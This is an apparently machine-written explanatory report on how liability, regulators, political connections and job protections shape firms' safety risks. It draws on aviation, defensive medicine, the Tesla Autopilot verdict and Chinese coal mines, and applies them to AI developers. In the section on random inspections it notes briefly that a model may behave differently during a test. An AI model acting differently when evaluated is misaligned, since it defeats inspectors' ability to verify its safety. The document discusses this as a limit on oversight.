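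Liability also affected which planes people flew. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and that sales of new small planes fell by 90% as a result. Owners kept flying older aircraft, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built planes, which crash more often. These figures depend on liability having caused most of the fall in sales, and other factors may have contributed. But they show how a rule meant to make new products safer can lead people to keep using older, more dangerous ones.

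Neither study of small aircraft shows whether the threat of lawsuits had made manufacturers design safer planes. Helland and Tabarrok held the design constant to isolate the behaviour of pilots.

### Doctors and extra tests

Active-duty personnel cannot sue over negligent care in American military hospitals. Their family members and retired personnel can, and all three groups can sue over negligent care in civilian hospitals.

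Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to study how doctors respond to the threat of a lawsuit. They compared the treatment of active-duty patients in military and civilian hospitals, then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in both, to remove differences between the hospitals that affect everyone. Sicker patients might still have chosen one kind of hospital over the other, so Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of 15 military hospitals, which pushed some patients into civilian care whatever their health. After a closure, the intensity of treatment for active-duty patients in the area rose by 3% to 4% relative to other patients.

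Spending on inpatients was about 5% lower when they could not sue. Most of the reduction came during diagnosis, and NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to these patients from the reduced testing.

A small harm could have gone undetected, however. About 0.47% of patients in the sample died within 90 days. If fewer tests had raised that rate by a tenth, about one more patient in every 2,100 would have died, which is hard to detect even in a sample of 2.4 million hospital records. The patients were also younger and healthier than most, and military doctors usually earn a salary, so they earn nothing extra by ordering another test. Private doctors who charge for each test might respond differently.

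The doctors clearly ordered more tests, which looks like greater care and would have satisfied a court asking whether they had ordered enough. But if the extra tests did little for patients, they mainly protected the doctors from liability. Researchers therefore cannot judge whether liability makes AI safer by the amount of testing alone.

### When liability deters

The results differ partly because different people controlled the risk.

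| Study | Whose behaviour changed | Could the people at risk protect themselves? | Did more liability reduce harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boomhower, oil drilling | Small drillers | Hardly | Yes |
| Akey and Appel, pollution | Subsidiaries and their parents | Hardly | Yes |
| Cohen and Dehejia, driving | Drivers | Partly | Yes |
| Helland and Tabarrok, aircraft | Owners and pilots | Yes | No, accidents rose |
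| Frakes and Gruber, hospitals | Doctors | Hardly | Not measurably |

Helland and Tabarrok use a model to explain why moving the cost of a crash from the manufacturer to the pilot can make flying safer. Both can spend money to make a crash less likely. If a crash costs L and the manufacturer pays a share s, preventing one saves the manufacturer s·L and the pilot (1 − s)·L. Neither saves the full amount, so both spend too little. If one of them pays the full cost of a crash, that party spends the right amount on prevention and the other has no financial reason to spend anything.

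Suppose the manufacturer pays 60% of the loss from an accident, and a $50 inspection that only the pilot can arrange would reduce expected losses by $100. The pilot skips the inspection because it would save them only $40. If the manufacturer's share falls to zero, the inspection saves the pilot the full $100, so the pilot pays for it. The 1994 law did something similar for old planes, whose manufacturers could no longer improve the design.

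This reasoning depends on the pilot being the person who suffers. When a company's chemicals reach someone else's drinking water, any loss the company doesn't pay for falls on people who can do little to prevent it. Reducing liability then makes the company less careful without making anyone else more careful. No-fault car insurance is an intermediate case, because drivers risk their own lives as well as other people's. They had good reasons to drive carefully under either rule, and the effect on deaths was fairly small.

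Pilots also had good information about the danger, since aviation is heavily regulated and owners can find out a great deal about a plane's safety. Helland and Tabarrok doubt that consumers in other markets would become as careful if they lost the right to sue. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the 1994 law, apparently because they valued keeping manufacturers in business more than being able to sue them.

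Liability also deters only companies that expect to pay. Large Texas drillers had enough assets to lose even before the bond rule, so it added little to what they stood to pay. Small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid liability, and the rule changed their behaviour. The same pattern appears among the subsidiaries that Akey and Appel studied. These results don't show that large companies ignore liability, because the studies tested what happens when a company gains or loses a way to avoid it, and a company that never planned to use one would not react.

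Reputation and professional standards may explain why patients fared no worse when doctors could not be sued. A doctor whose patients die needlessly can still lose the respect of colleagues, and most doctors want their patients to recover. None of the five studies measured reputation, so this remains an interpretation. If it is correct, liability should matter most where customers and colleagues cannot see a mistake or do not suffer from it, as with a leaking well on remote land.

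### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

These studies describe thousands of ordinary decisions, but companies that make automated products often worry more about a single large damages award. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

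In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla had argued that the driver was entirely at fault (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). The award against Tesla was $200 million in punitive damages and $42.6 million in compensation (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

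The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the award, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

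In the appeal, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups warned that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages companies to make better and safer products. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That limit would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

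So far, Tesla has appealed the verdict and may never have to pay the large sum it owes. It is much harder to tell whether the verdict has made Autopilot safer. Tesla also faced a possible halt to its sales in California over how it marketed Autopilot, but avoided the halt, according to a February 2026 headline in Claims Journal. If Tesla changed the name, marketing or warnings after the verdict in August 2025, it may have been responding to California. The verdict cannot explain earlier changes, although the lawsuit leading up to it might.

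A researcher could compare Autopilot with driver-assistance systems from other carmakers, and check whether Tesla made the same changes in countries where American juries have no power. But rival carmakers also read about the verdict, and if they became more careful along with Tesla, the comparison between carmakers would show no effect.

Some features of the case would recur with AI. The company and the user shared control, and neither victim had chosen to use the product. More than seven years after the crash, the amount Tesla would pay was still uncertain.

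### What carries over to AI

AI developers resemble aircraft manufacturers in some cases and polluters in others. A business that lets an AI system edit its files can keep backups and limit what the system can reach. If the developer paid for every lost file, the business might keep fewer backups, just as pilots took fewer precautions while they could sue. A hospital attacked by somebody else's AI model can secure its computers, but it cannot control how the developer trained or protected the model. The evidence from drilling and pollution is more relevant to that kind of harm, and it favours making the developer pay.

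The richest AI companies, like large drillers, could pay for the damage they cause in all but the worst disasters, so a compulsory bond would have to be very large to change what they do. Boomhower's results suggest that requiring one would also push the weakest companies out of the market. That might help if those companies were the least careful, as they were in Texas. But insurers could judge oil companies by their safety records, and they know much less about which AI developers are likely to cause a disaster.

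The hospital results suggest that developers may test defensively, adding tests because a jury would expect them, even though they reveal few faults. A developer could double its testing time without making its systems much safer. This risk seems greater for AI than for medicine, since doctors at least know which tests have helped patients.

Researchers also had many accidents to count. Helland and Tabarrok's data include 1,778 small-plane accidents in 1993 alone. Serious AI incidents are much rarer. Suppose two groups of AI companies would each have 10 serious incidents a year under the same liability, and heavier liability for one group reduces its incidents by 10%. Researchers would need about 150 years of data, with 1,500 incidents in the group with lighter liability, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If heavier liability halved the number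 of incidents, they would need about 47 incidents in the lighter-liability group, or roughly five years of data.

Any count of incidents would also miss harm that nobody can trace to a model. Companies facing heavier liability might hide more incidents, so the recorded number could fall even if the true number did not, and liability would look more effective than it was.

### A study that could settle the question

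Disasters are too rare to count, so a better study would measure what developers do before a release and how many faults remain afterwards. The European Union's new product liability rules will provide some evidence, but they start on the same date for every developer, and companies that sell worldwide may change their American products too. Texas produced better evidence because its drillers came under the bond rule at different times.

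There are too few frontier developers to copy the Texas study directly, but each releases many products and updates. A government could choose half of the low-risk releases by lottery and promise to pay half of any damages for them, while developers would pay in full for the rest. The government would announce the result before testing began.

In the testing-time example, a developer tests for nearly three weeks longer if it expects to pay for all the harm instead of half. If testing times for otherwise similar releases typically vary by about four weeks, researchers would need around 35 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Several large companies could supply that many releases in a year or two. Outside testers would check every release with the same undisclosed set of tests. If developers tested for longer but the outside testers found just as many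 faults, the extra work would have been defensive.

The same study could test the argument for common rules. The lottery would assign the same liability to every competitor at the same time in some product markets, and assign it to each company separately in others. If full liability lengthened testing only when rivals faced it too, competition would be the main obstacle to longer testing, which would be strong evidence for common rules.

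Teams within a company share tools and habits, so a team with full liability might make its colleagues more careful, and the study would then understate the effect. Developers might also behave differently because they knew researchers were watching. The largest gap is that the study could not cover models that might cause a catastrophe, because no government could responsibly reduce liability for them by lottery. Researchers would have to infer how companies would treat those models from how they treat low-risk products, and a company that tests a shopping assistant carefully might still take more risks when it has much more to gain.

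## How political institutions and regulators change the risks firms take

Two countries with the same safety law can have very different accident rates if only one enforces it. Political scientists have long argued that a country's institutions affect how much risk its companies take. This matters for AI because companies in the United States and China, which have very different governments, train most of the leading models. Studies of firms in one country whose regulators changed are more informative than comparisons between whole countries, which are weak evidence.

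### What comparative politics predicts

David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compared British and American environmental rules. British inspectors negotiated informally with factory owners and seldom prosecuted them, while American agencies wrote detailed rules and fought companies over them in court. Vogel found that the American approach caused more conflict without clearly producing better results. If the same is true of AI, developers with strict, hostile regulators will spend more on lawyers but accept about as much risk as developers whose regulators negotiate.

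National styles of regulation can also change. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), Vogel showed that American rules on health and environmental risks were often stricter than European ones until about 1990, after which European rules were often stricter. A permanent national attitude to risk cannot explain that reversal.

Sheila Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares how Britain, Germany and the United States handled biotechnology, including what each country accepted as proof of safety. American regulators mostly judged the finished products, whereas British regulators paid more attention to the process of genetic modification. This suggests that AI developers will look hardest for the risks their regulators ask about. A company releasing one model in two countries would then run different tests for each, and might miss a danger that neither regulator had thought of.

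In *Adversarial Legalism* (2001), Robert Kagan describes how Americans use lawyers and courts to settle questions that other rich democracies leave to officials. Courts let an outsider challenge a company that has friends in government, but they are slow, expensive and hard to predict. American AI developers are therefore likely to be more careful about harms that give a plaintiff a strong case than about harms that nobody can trace. Kagan and Lee Axelrad tested the wider theory in *Regulatory Encounters* (2000) by comparing multinational companies' operations in the United States with their operations abroad. The American operations usually had higher legal costs but offered similar protection.

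In *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), Peter Hall and David Soskice link innovation to how an economy organises jobs and finance. In "liberal" market economies such as the United States, firms can hire and fire easily and raise money from investors who want fast growth, which suits radical innovation. In "coordinated" ones such as Germany, long-term jobs and patient lenders suit gradual improvement. On this theory, American developers should launch unfamiliar products sooner, and German developers should spend longer refining familiar ones. But Mark Zachary Taylor found in 2004 that the patent evidence for the theory depended heavily on the United States, which may be unusual for other reasons. Novelty is also different from risk, since a radically new product can be safe and a small update can remove an important safeguard.

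### Accidents in different countries

An obvious way to test such theories is to count accidents. Beck (2016), in *The Risk Implications of Globalisation*, examined 105 major industrial disasters since 1971 and found consistently more deaths per disaster in developing countries. The explanations he considers include weak regulation, weak unions and weak democratic institutions. He also discusses crowded housing beside factories and poor medical care, which affect how many people an accident kills whatever risk the company accepted. If two firms each ran a 1% chance of a gas leak, a leak at the one beside a shantytown would kill far more people.

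*Dying for Globalization?* (Blanton and Peksen, 2017) compared 137 countries from 1971 to 2012 and found that major industrial accidents were more likely in countries more open to the world economy. Accidents were more strongly associated with government policies that removed barriers to trade and investment than with trade and investment themselves. Governments competing for foreign money may be less strict about safety, or countries opening their markets may also be building more factories. The study concerns globalisation, so it does not show whether democracies are safer than autocracies.

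Companies can also move their risks to another country. In the late 1970s a German firm took apart its asbestos factory in Hamburg and rebuilt it in Cape Town. Beck attributes the move to South Africa's weaker rules and unions. Recorded accidents in Germany would have fallen even though the firm was no more careful. An AI developer could similarly train its riskiest models abroad, and its customers might not notice any difference.

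Countries with few inspectors may also fail to record many accidents. For these reasons, a country's accident rate is a poor guide to how much risk a firm there accepts. Within a single country, researchers can compare firms that operate under the same laws and report to the same agencies.

### Chinese firms with friends in government

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, followed publicly traded Chinese companies in nine dangerous industries, including coal, chemicals and construction, from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a provincial or central government post of at least that rank. Connected companies had 0.084 worker deaths per 1,000 employees each year, compared with 0.024 at other companies. At those rates, a connected company with 10,000 workers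 would have about eight deaths in ten years, instead of two.

Some of this gap has other causes, since connected companies were larger and the state owned more of them. After allowing for such differences, Fisman and Wang found a death rate two to three times as high at connected companies. The gap also appeared within the same company as connected executives came and went, so a permanent feature of the company, such as an especially dangerous mine, is unlikely to explain it.

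Regulators seem to have been more lenient with politically connected companies unless somebody died. Among companies that were connected in only some years, when nobody died, the press reported major safety violations in 4.6% of unconnected years and no connected years. This difference could be chance, because the numbers are small. In years with a fatal accident, the press reported safety violations about equally often, at 16%, whether or not the company was connected. The difference in pollution fines is clearer, as companies were fined in 7% of connected years and 17% of unconnected years.

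Cutting corners on safety was probably profitable, since connected companies earned about one percentage point more on their assets than others. Chinese rules required chemical companies to set aside about 0.7% of their revenue for safety, and construction companies 2% of their costs, so avoiding that spending could account for a fair part of the extra profit. Investors reacted when the protection ended, and connected companies' shares fell by over 8% relative to those of other companies in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident.

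The executives lost much less. Fisman and Wang found 26 cases in which a company lost its political connection in the year after a fatal accident. In 19 of them, the departing executives moved to senior jobs at other companies. A penalty that falls on shareholders may therefore do little to change how much risk the decision-maker accepts, and the same could be true of an AI executive who can easily find another job.

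Connected companies might also find it easier to hide deaths, but that would make the true gap larger than the measured one. Accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to conceal, were more than three times as common at connected companies. Companies may instead have hired former officials because they already expected accidents, but then investors should have been less surprised when the accidents happened. Still, the connections were not random, and Fisman and Wang warn against treating the results as proof of causation.

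### Why an official may not inspect

Fisman and Wang explain the pattern with a model of an official who decides whether to inspect a firm. Inspecting costs the official something, which we can call a. It costs more at a connected firm, because the official may make a powerful enemy. If a firm that cuts corners has a chance p of a fatal accident in each of two years, its chance of having one over the whole period is p(2 − p). A fatal accident costs the official's career an amount D. Inspecting is worthwhile only if enough firms are cutting corners, and the share that does so settles at

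r = a / (p(2 − p)·D)

If the share of firms cutting corners is below the figure the formula gives, the official stops inspecting, which tempts more firms to cut corners. If the share is above that figure, the official inspects every firm, so firms gain nothing by cutting corners. If the figure is above 100%, the official never inspects and every firm cuts corners.

Suppose an unsafe firm has a 10% chance of a fatal accident each year, and so a 19% chance over two years. Suppose also that inspecting an ordinary firm is as bad for the official as losing $5,000, and inspecting a politically connected one is as bad as losing $25,000.

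| Cost of a fatal accident to the official's career | Ordinary firms that cut corners | Connected firms that cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 26% | 100% |
| $500,000 | 5% | 26% |

If an accident would do $100,000 of damage to the official's career, the official expects to lose at most $19,000 by not inspecting a connected firm, which is less than the $25,000 cost of an inspection. If accidents do more damage, the official starts inspecting connected firms, and the gap between connected and unconnected firms shrinks from 74 percentage points to 21.

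A larger fine for breaking the rules lets the regulator inspect less often, but it does not change the share of firms cutting corners unless it is high enough to deter them without any inspections. A legislature that raises penalties without changing the regulator's incentives may therefore fail to reduce corner-cutting.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it supervises instead of the public, can develop without bribery or dishonesty. For example, an AI regulator might be reluctant to inspect a developer because it needs the developer's help to understand a model, because its staff hope to work for the developer later, or because the government considers the company a national asset. Outside testers who rely on voluntary access have a similar problem.

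### When provinces took over the coal mines

Before 1998, the Ministry of Coal Industry in Beijing ran China's most important state coal mines, which produced nearly half of the country's coal. Many were losing money. In March 1998 the central government handed the mines to the provinces, along with responsibility for their safety. The provinces also received the taxes the mines paid, so they gained when the mines they supervised produced more. In February 2001 the central government took back safety supervision but not management.

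An early draft of Jia and Nie's study, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), compared death rates in 22 Chinese provinces from 1995 to 2005. While the provinces were in charge of the mines, the death rate rose by about half its average of 2.5 deaths per million tonnes of coal. Higher output does not seem to explain the rise, because death rates tended to be lower where production was higher.

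Every province changed at the same time, so other events between 1998 and 2000 might have caused the increase. Jia and Nie therefore also compared provinces by whether the vice-governor responsible for industrial safety was born there. They reasoned that mine managers could collude more easily with a native vice-governor, because illegal deals depend on trust. During the three years of provincial control, death rates were about twice as high in provinces with a native safety official as in the others. Having a native official made no measurable difference before 1998 or after 2001. The higher death rates are more striking because officials might be expected to protect people from their own province.

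*Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), the published version, reports more cautiously that decentralisation was correlated with higher death rates. Collusion between officials and mine managers is hard to observe directly, but it sometimes comes to light, as it did after local officials in Nandan County helped a mine owner cover up a flood that killed 81 miners in 2001. It later emerged that the county head had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

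These decisions were often about speed. At a mine in Henan province in 2010, gas passed the legal limit 22 hours before it exploded, but the managers ignored the warning. They had the equipment to detect the danger, and a supervisor with the authority and will to stop work could have prevented the deaths. AI developers may face similar choices when a monitoring system raises an alarm during an expensive training run.

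Coal mining shows the danger of giving supervision to whoever gains from production. A national government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals has much the same conflict of interest as a province that taxes its mines. A local government with no AI companies but many potential victims might be stricter.

### Promotion targets and death ceilings

Chinese officials used to win promotion largely through economic growth. In 2004 the central government began giving each province a "death ceiling", an annual limit on accidental deaths, which the province divided among its cities. Provinces later began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of officials who missed their targets, and 20 of the 31 provinces had them by 2014.

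In the model above, these rules raise D. NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* (2015), a summary of Fisman and Wang's study, reports that after provinces adopted them, death rates fell by 86% at connected firms and 30% at others. The 30% drop may have little to do with the rules, because deaths were falling across the whole sample in those years. The larger drop at connected firms is harder to attribute to that general decline, and it remained when Fisman and Wang allowed for separate trends in each province. However, provinces chose when to adopt the rules, and those that depended more on coal were more likely to adopt them.

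In provinces with the new rules, connected firms were about 15 percentage points less likely than other firms to receive a pollution fine, while elsewhere the two groups hardly differed. Fisman and Wang suggest that connected firms stopped using their influence to avoid safety rules and used it to avoid pollution rules instead. A similar shift could happen with AI if a government judged its regulators only on how many cyberattacks they prevented. Those regulators would have a reason to neglect other harms, such as dangerous medical advice.

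Officials can also meet a target by changing the figures. A later study by the same two economists, *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), compared the deaths each province reported with its ceiling. Totals just below the ceiling were far more common than totals just above it. If officials had reported honestly, the two should have been about equally common, because officials can't control accidents precisely enough to finish just under a limit. Some of them had probably manipulated the reports.

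The study also found that deaths fell further in provinces that gave city officials their own safety incentives. Some of the improvement may therefore have been real, although reported deaths alone cannot show how much. An AI law that punished developers for exceeding a set number of incidents would create the same temptation to underreport. Regulators could check whether reported incident counts cluster just below the limit, or compare developers' reports with complaints from customers and hospitals.

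Targets can also set off a race. Shi and Xi, in *Race to Safety*, found that coal-mine deaths in a Chinese city rose and fell with deaths in other cities of the same province. Distance between the cities made little difference and the pattern stopped at the provincial border, so shared geology is an unlikely cause. The pattern fits a system in which a province ranks its city officials against one another. An official has to improve safety when rival cities do, but can relax when they have many accidents. Competition for promotion could therefore reduce risk because it rewards safety, whereas the races between AI developers described earlier reward speed and increase risk.

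### Fewer mining deaths without democracy

China's mines became much safer without a change of regime. Deaths in its coal mines fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to 333 in 2018, according to official figures. In the United States, more than 3,200 coal miners died in 1907, even though the country was a democracy. There are still good reasons to expect democracies to be safer, because voters can remove a government that ignores accidents, and independent newspapers and unions can expose dangerous employers.

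China's coal-death figures deserve some suspicion because officials had reasons to hide deaths. But in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, Wright (2021) considers it almost impossible that safety failed to improve. He attributes the progress partly to economic development, changes in the labour market and the industry's financial health, but concludes that government policy was central to its speed and size. The improvement has continued, with deaths in all types of mine falling by 6.1% in 2025, according to official figures in China Daily's *China reports fewer coal mining accidents, fatalities in 2025* (2025).

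On 22 May 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi province killed 82 people. It was China's deadliest mining accident since 2009. State media first reported at least 90 deaths. Local officials then corrected the figure and blamed the error partly on the company, which had no clear count of its workers, according to The Straits Times' *China lowers death toll in Shanxi coal mine disaster to 82*. The state-run People's Daily called on its front page for an end to putting development before safety.

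The authorities quickly closed all four of the owner's mines and detained its executives. In June, Liang (2026) reported in *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast* that a deputy head of Shanxi's emergency management department was under investigation. By 19 July, six people at the Shanxi bureau of the national mine safety agency were also under investigation, according to the Chinese news report *国家矿山安全监察局山西局已有6人被查* (吴, 2026). An investigation does not prove wrongdoing, but if the national agency's inspectors did fail, centralising supervision had not been enough to keep them independent.

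The stricter safety checks after the explosion also reduced supply, and China's coal output in June was 9.7% lower than a year earlier, according to Mining Weekly's *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident* (2026). The drop was about 41 million tonnes. An authoritarian government can impose a loss of this size on a whole industry within weeks. It can also go back to favouring output once public attention fades, with few independent courts or newspapers to object.

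Information and officials' incentives seem to matter more than whether a country is a democracy, although democracy can affect both. Jia and Nie found lower death rates in Chinese provinces that published more newspapers per person, even though the state controlled the press. They call this finding very preliminary, and it was no longer statistically significant when they compared different years under the same official. If it is right, even a limited press can help a central government find out what local officials are hiding.

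### Random inspections and press releases

Better incentives for inspectors will save lives only if inspections make workplaces safer. Careful and careless firms attract different numbers of inspections, so comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones can mislead. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem in a 2012 study of California, where the state's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not.

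Injuries fell by 9.4% at inspected workplaces relative to uninspected ones, and their cost fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or a firm's chance of survival. A sample of that size could have missed a small loss, but the result counts against the view that inspections do little except raise costs. The true benefit may be larger, because the prospect of a random visit could also have made the uninspected workplaces more careful.

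Publicity can extend the effect of an inspection to other workplaces. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson compared outcomes after fines just above and just below this cutoff, where employers' violations were about equally serious. After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

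These are among the strongest results on oversight in any industry, but they concern familiar hazards. An inspector knows that a saw needs a guard and can see whether it has one. AI inspectors have no comparable checklist for a model's most dangerous behaviour, and a model may behave differently during a test. Inspections should work better for what inspectors can already verify, such as whether a developer has secured its computers, investigated earlier incidents and run the tests it promised.

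Press releases might also affect the leading AI companies differently, because journalists already follow them closely, whereas Johnson studied thousands of employers that seldom appear in the news. Publicity would add most if it revealed something outsiders could not otherwise learn, such as a failed security inspection.

### What the public accepts

The best international data on attitudes to AI cover the public. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, found in a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries that people in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI. A country five points higher on a ten-point democracy index scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on 1-to-7 scales of AI acceptance and perceived trustworthiness, after adjusting for income, education, age, knowledge of AI and similar differences. The result was similar with democracy scores from 2017,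 before the AI boom, and without China and three Middle Eastern countries with unusually high acceptance. But these country averages from a single point in time cannot show that political institutions caused the difference.

The survey measured whether people approved of the use of AI, not how large a chance of disaster they would tolerate for an earlier release, so it does not show that developers in autocracies accept more risk. Someone may approve of AI because they think the government has made it safe. In that case, stricter oversight would increase public acceptance while reducing the risk that developers take.

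The people who decide when to release a model are also few and unrepresentative. They may have trained in one country and work in another, and they sell to customers in dozens more. Public opinion may still influence them, but the direction is unclear. Public trust makes an early release easier to sell, while suspicion might persuade a developer to test for longer or merely to spend more on advertising.

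### A survey of the people who decide

Nobody appears to have surveyed AI developers across several countries about how much risk they would accept for an earlier release. Asking them how dangerous they think AI is would not be enough, because two executives could agree that a release carries a 2% chance of disaster and still differ on whether to go ahead.

A useful survey would ask respondents to choose between releasing a model now, with a 4% chance of an accident that does $1 billion of harm to outsiders, and waiting two weeks to reduce that chance to 2%. The delay would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so someone who finds the two options equally attractive values each week at $10 million of expected harm to other people. Someone who would wait up to four weeks for the same reduction values each week at $5 million, and so accepts less risk for speed.

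Researchers would randomly assign respondents to read that a rival was about to release a model, that their own company would pay for any harm its model caused, or that a regulator had to approve the model before release. Their answers would show whether competition, liability and oversight change what people say they would do. Researchers should survey executives, managers and engineers separately.

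Comparing countries would still be difficult, because each has few frontier developers and colleagues tend to think alike. Suppose researchers interviewed 50 people at each of five companies in one country, and differences between companies accounted for a fifth of the variation in their answers. The 250 interviews would then provide only as much information as about 23 independent ones. Including smaller developers would help, as would comparing offices of the same company in different countries, as Kagan and Axelrad did.

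Some employees would be afraid to answer honestly, especially where companies or governments punish criticism. Researchers can protect them by having each person privately toss a coin, say yes if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails. If 60% say yes when asked whether they have seen a manager ignore a serious warning, researchers can estimate that 20% really have, without knowing who. They could then compare each company's answers with its later behaviour, including how long it tested new models and how many known faults remained when it released them.

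## Whether job protection lets engineers put safety before a deadline

Employees who are afraid to answer a survey honestly are unlikely to tell a manager to delay a launch. Supporters of labour protections think many engineers would accept a later release for a safer product but keep quiet because they could lose their jobs for objecting. If so, protecting them from dismissal would lead to longer testing. But engineers may be no more cautious than their employers, or they may have no say over the release date.

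### From noticing a fault to delaying a release

An engineer's caution delays a release only if the engineer notices a fault and reports it, and someone with the power to postpone the release takes the report seriously and decides to do so. Suppose engineers notice 80% of serious faults and report half of those, managers take half of the reports seriously, and half of the reports they take seriously lead to a delay. Then 10% of serious faults delay a release. A law that led engineers to report every fault they noticed would raise that to 20%. If managers also delayed the release for every report they took seriously, it would rise to 40%.

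The threat of dismissal mainly discourages reporting. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not forbid. The threat is greater for foreign engineers on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers. After losing a job, they have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change visa status or leave the country.

Pay in company shares can discourage engineers from reporting safety problems that would delay a release, even if nobody threatens their jobs. If a delay would cut the share price by 5%, an engineer who owns $2 million of shares would lose $100,000 by causing it. The manager who receives the report may own even more. Shares also lose value after a disaster, so they give staff a reason to prevent accidents that would hurt the company, but not harm that the company will never pay for.

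Confidentiality terms matter when managers ignore an engineer's safety concern and the engineer wants to warn somebody outside the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The next month, current and former employees of several AI companies argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because many AI risks involve nothing illegal.

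### What engineers say about deadlines

In a 2024 survey of 1,000 software developers and engineers, 75% linked deadlines to weaker safety, but sources differ in how they word this result. According to BlackBerry QNX (2024), these respondents acknowledged that urgency often forces them to compromise on key safety requirements. According to a Canadian Press report in the Ottawa Business Journal, they said only that pressure to deliver on time and on budget "could be compromising" safety. A developer could agree with the milder statement without ever having released anything unsafe.

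The research agency Coleman Parkes ran the survey, but QNX paid for it and sells the pre-certified software it recommends. The respondents write embedded software, which runs inside products such as cars and medical devices, so few of them are likely to train AI models. About 90% said their organisations prioritised safety. When asked why safety might not be a priority, 46% cited cost pressure and 35% a lack of resources. The survey is reasonable evidence that engineers feel pressure, but an engineer can think a deadline endangers safety and still prefer to meet it.

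*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 developers who build products on AI models trained by others, and a survey of another 86. About 74% of those surveyed agreed that a lack of money and time made safety harder to achieve, and 83% said the same about a lack of staff. Many also had trouble recognising hazards. One developer said there was no measure for deciding whether a model was safe enough, and 85% of those surveyed agreed that such gaps in testing were a problem.

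Company rules can make it easier for engineers to be cautious. One developer told Gao and colleagues that if the legal or compliance team says no, "I just stop". That developer does not have to argue with a manager about the deadline. A large company in the study required staff to encrypt data before moving it, while a small team relied on a spoken agreement to keep devices with sensitive data in the office. An engineer on the small team would have to hold hurried colleagues to that agreement.

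*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar 2016 survey that defined safety differently. About 59% thought research institutions should review possible harms before publishing. Almost a third said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation worked on lethal autonomous weapons, but few had probably faced that choice. Only 17% of the people invited took part, and participants were more likely than non-participants to work at universities.

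These surveys cannot show that engineers are more cautious than executives, because executives did not answer the same questions in any of them. An episode at OpenAI suggests that employees do not always side with those who restrain management. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The board had not cited a particular safety dispute, so the employees were not voting on safety. But they used their bargaining power against the only body that could dismiss the chief executive. The crisis also threatened a planned sale of their shares.

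### Why engineers hide shortcuts

A deadline can also make an engineer less careful than the employer would like. Robert Austin, a management researcher, modelled two software developers who work for the same manager. Each sometimes gets an unrealistic deadline, and must then report a delay or take a shortcut that the manager cannot see. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on students at a German university.

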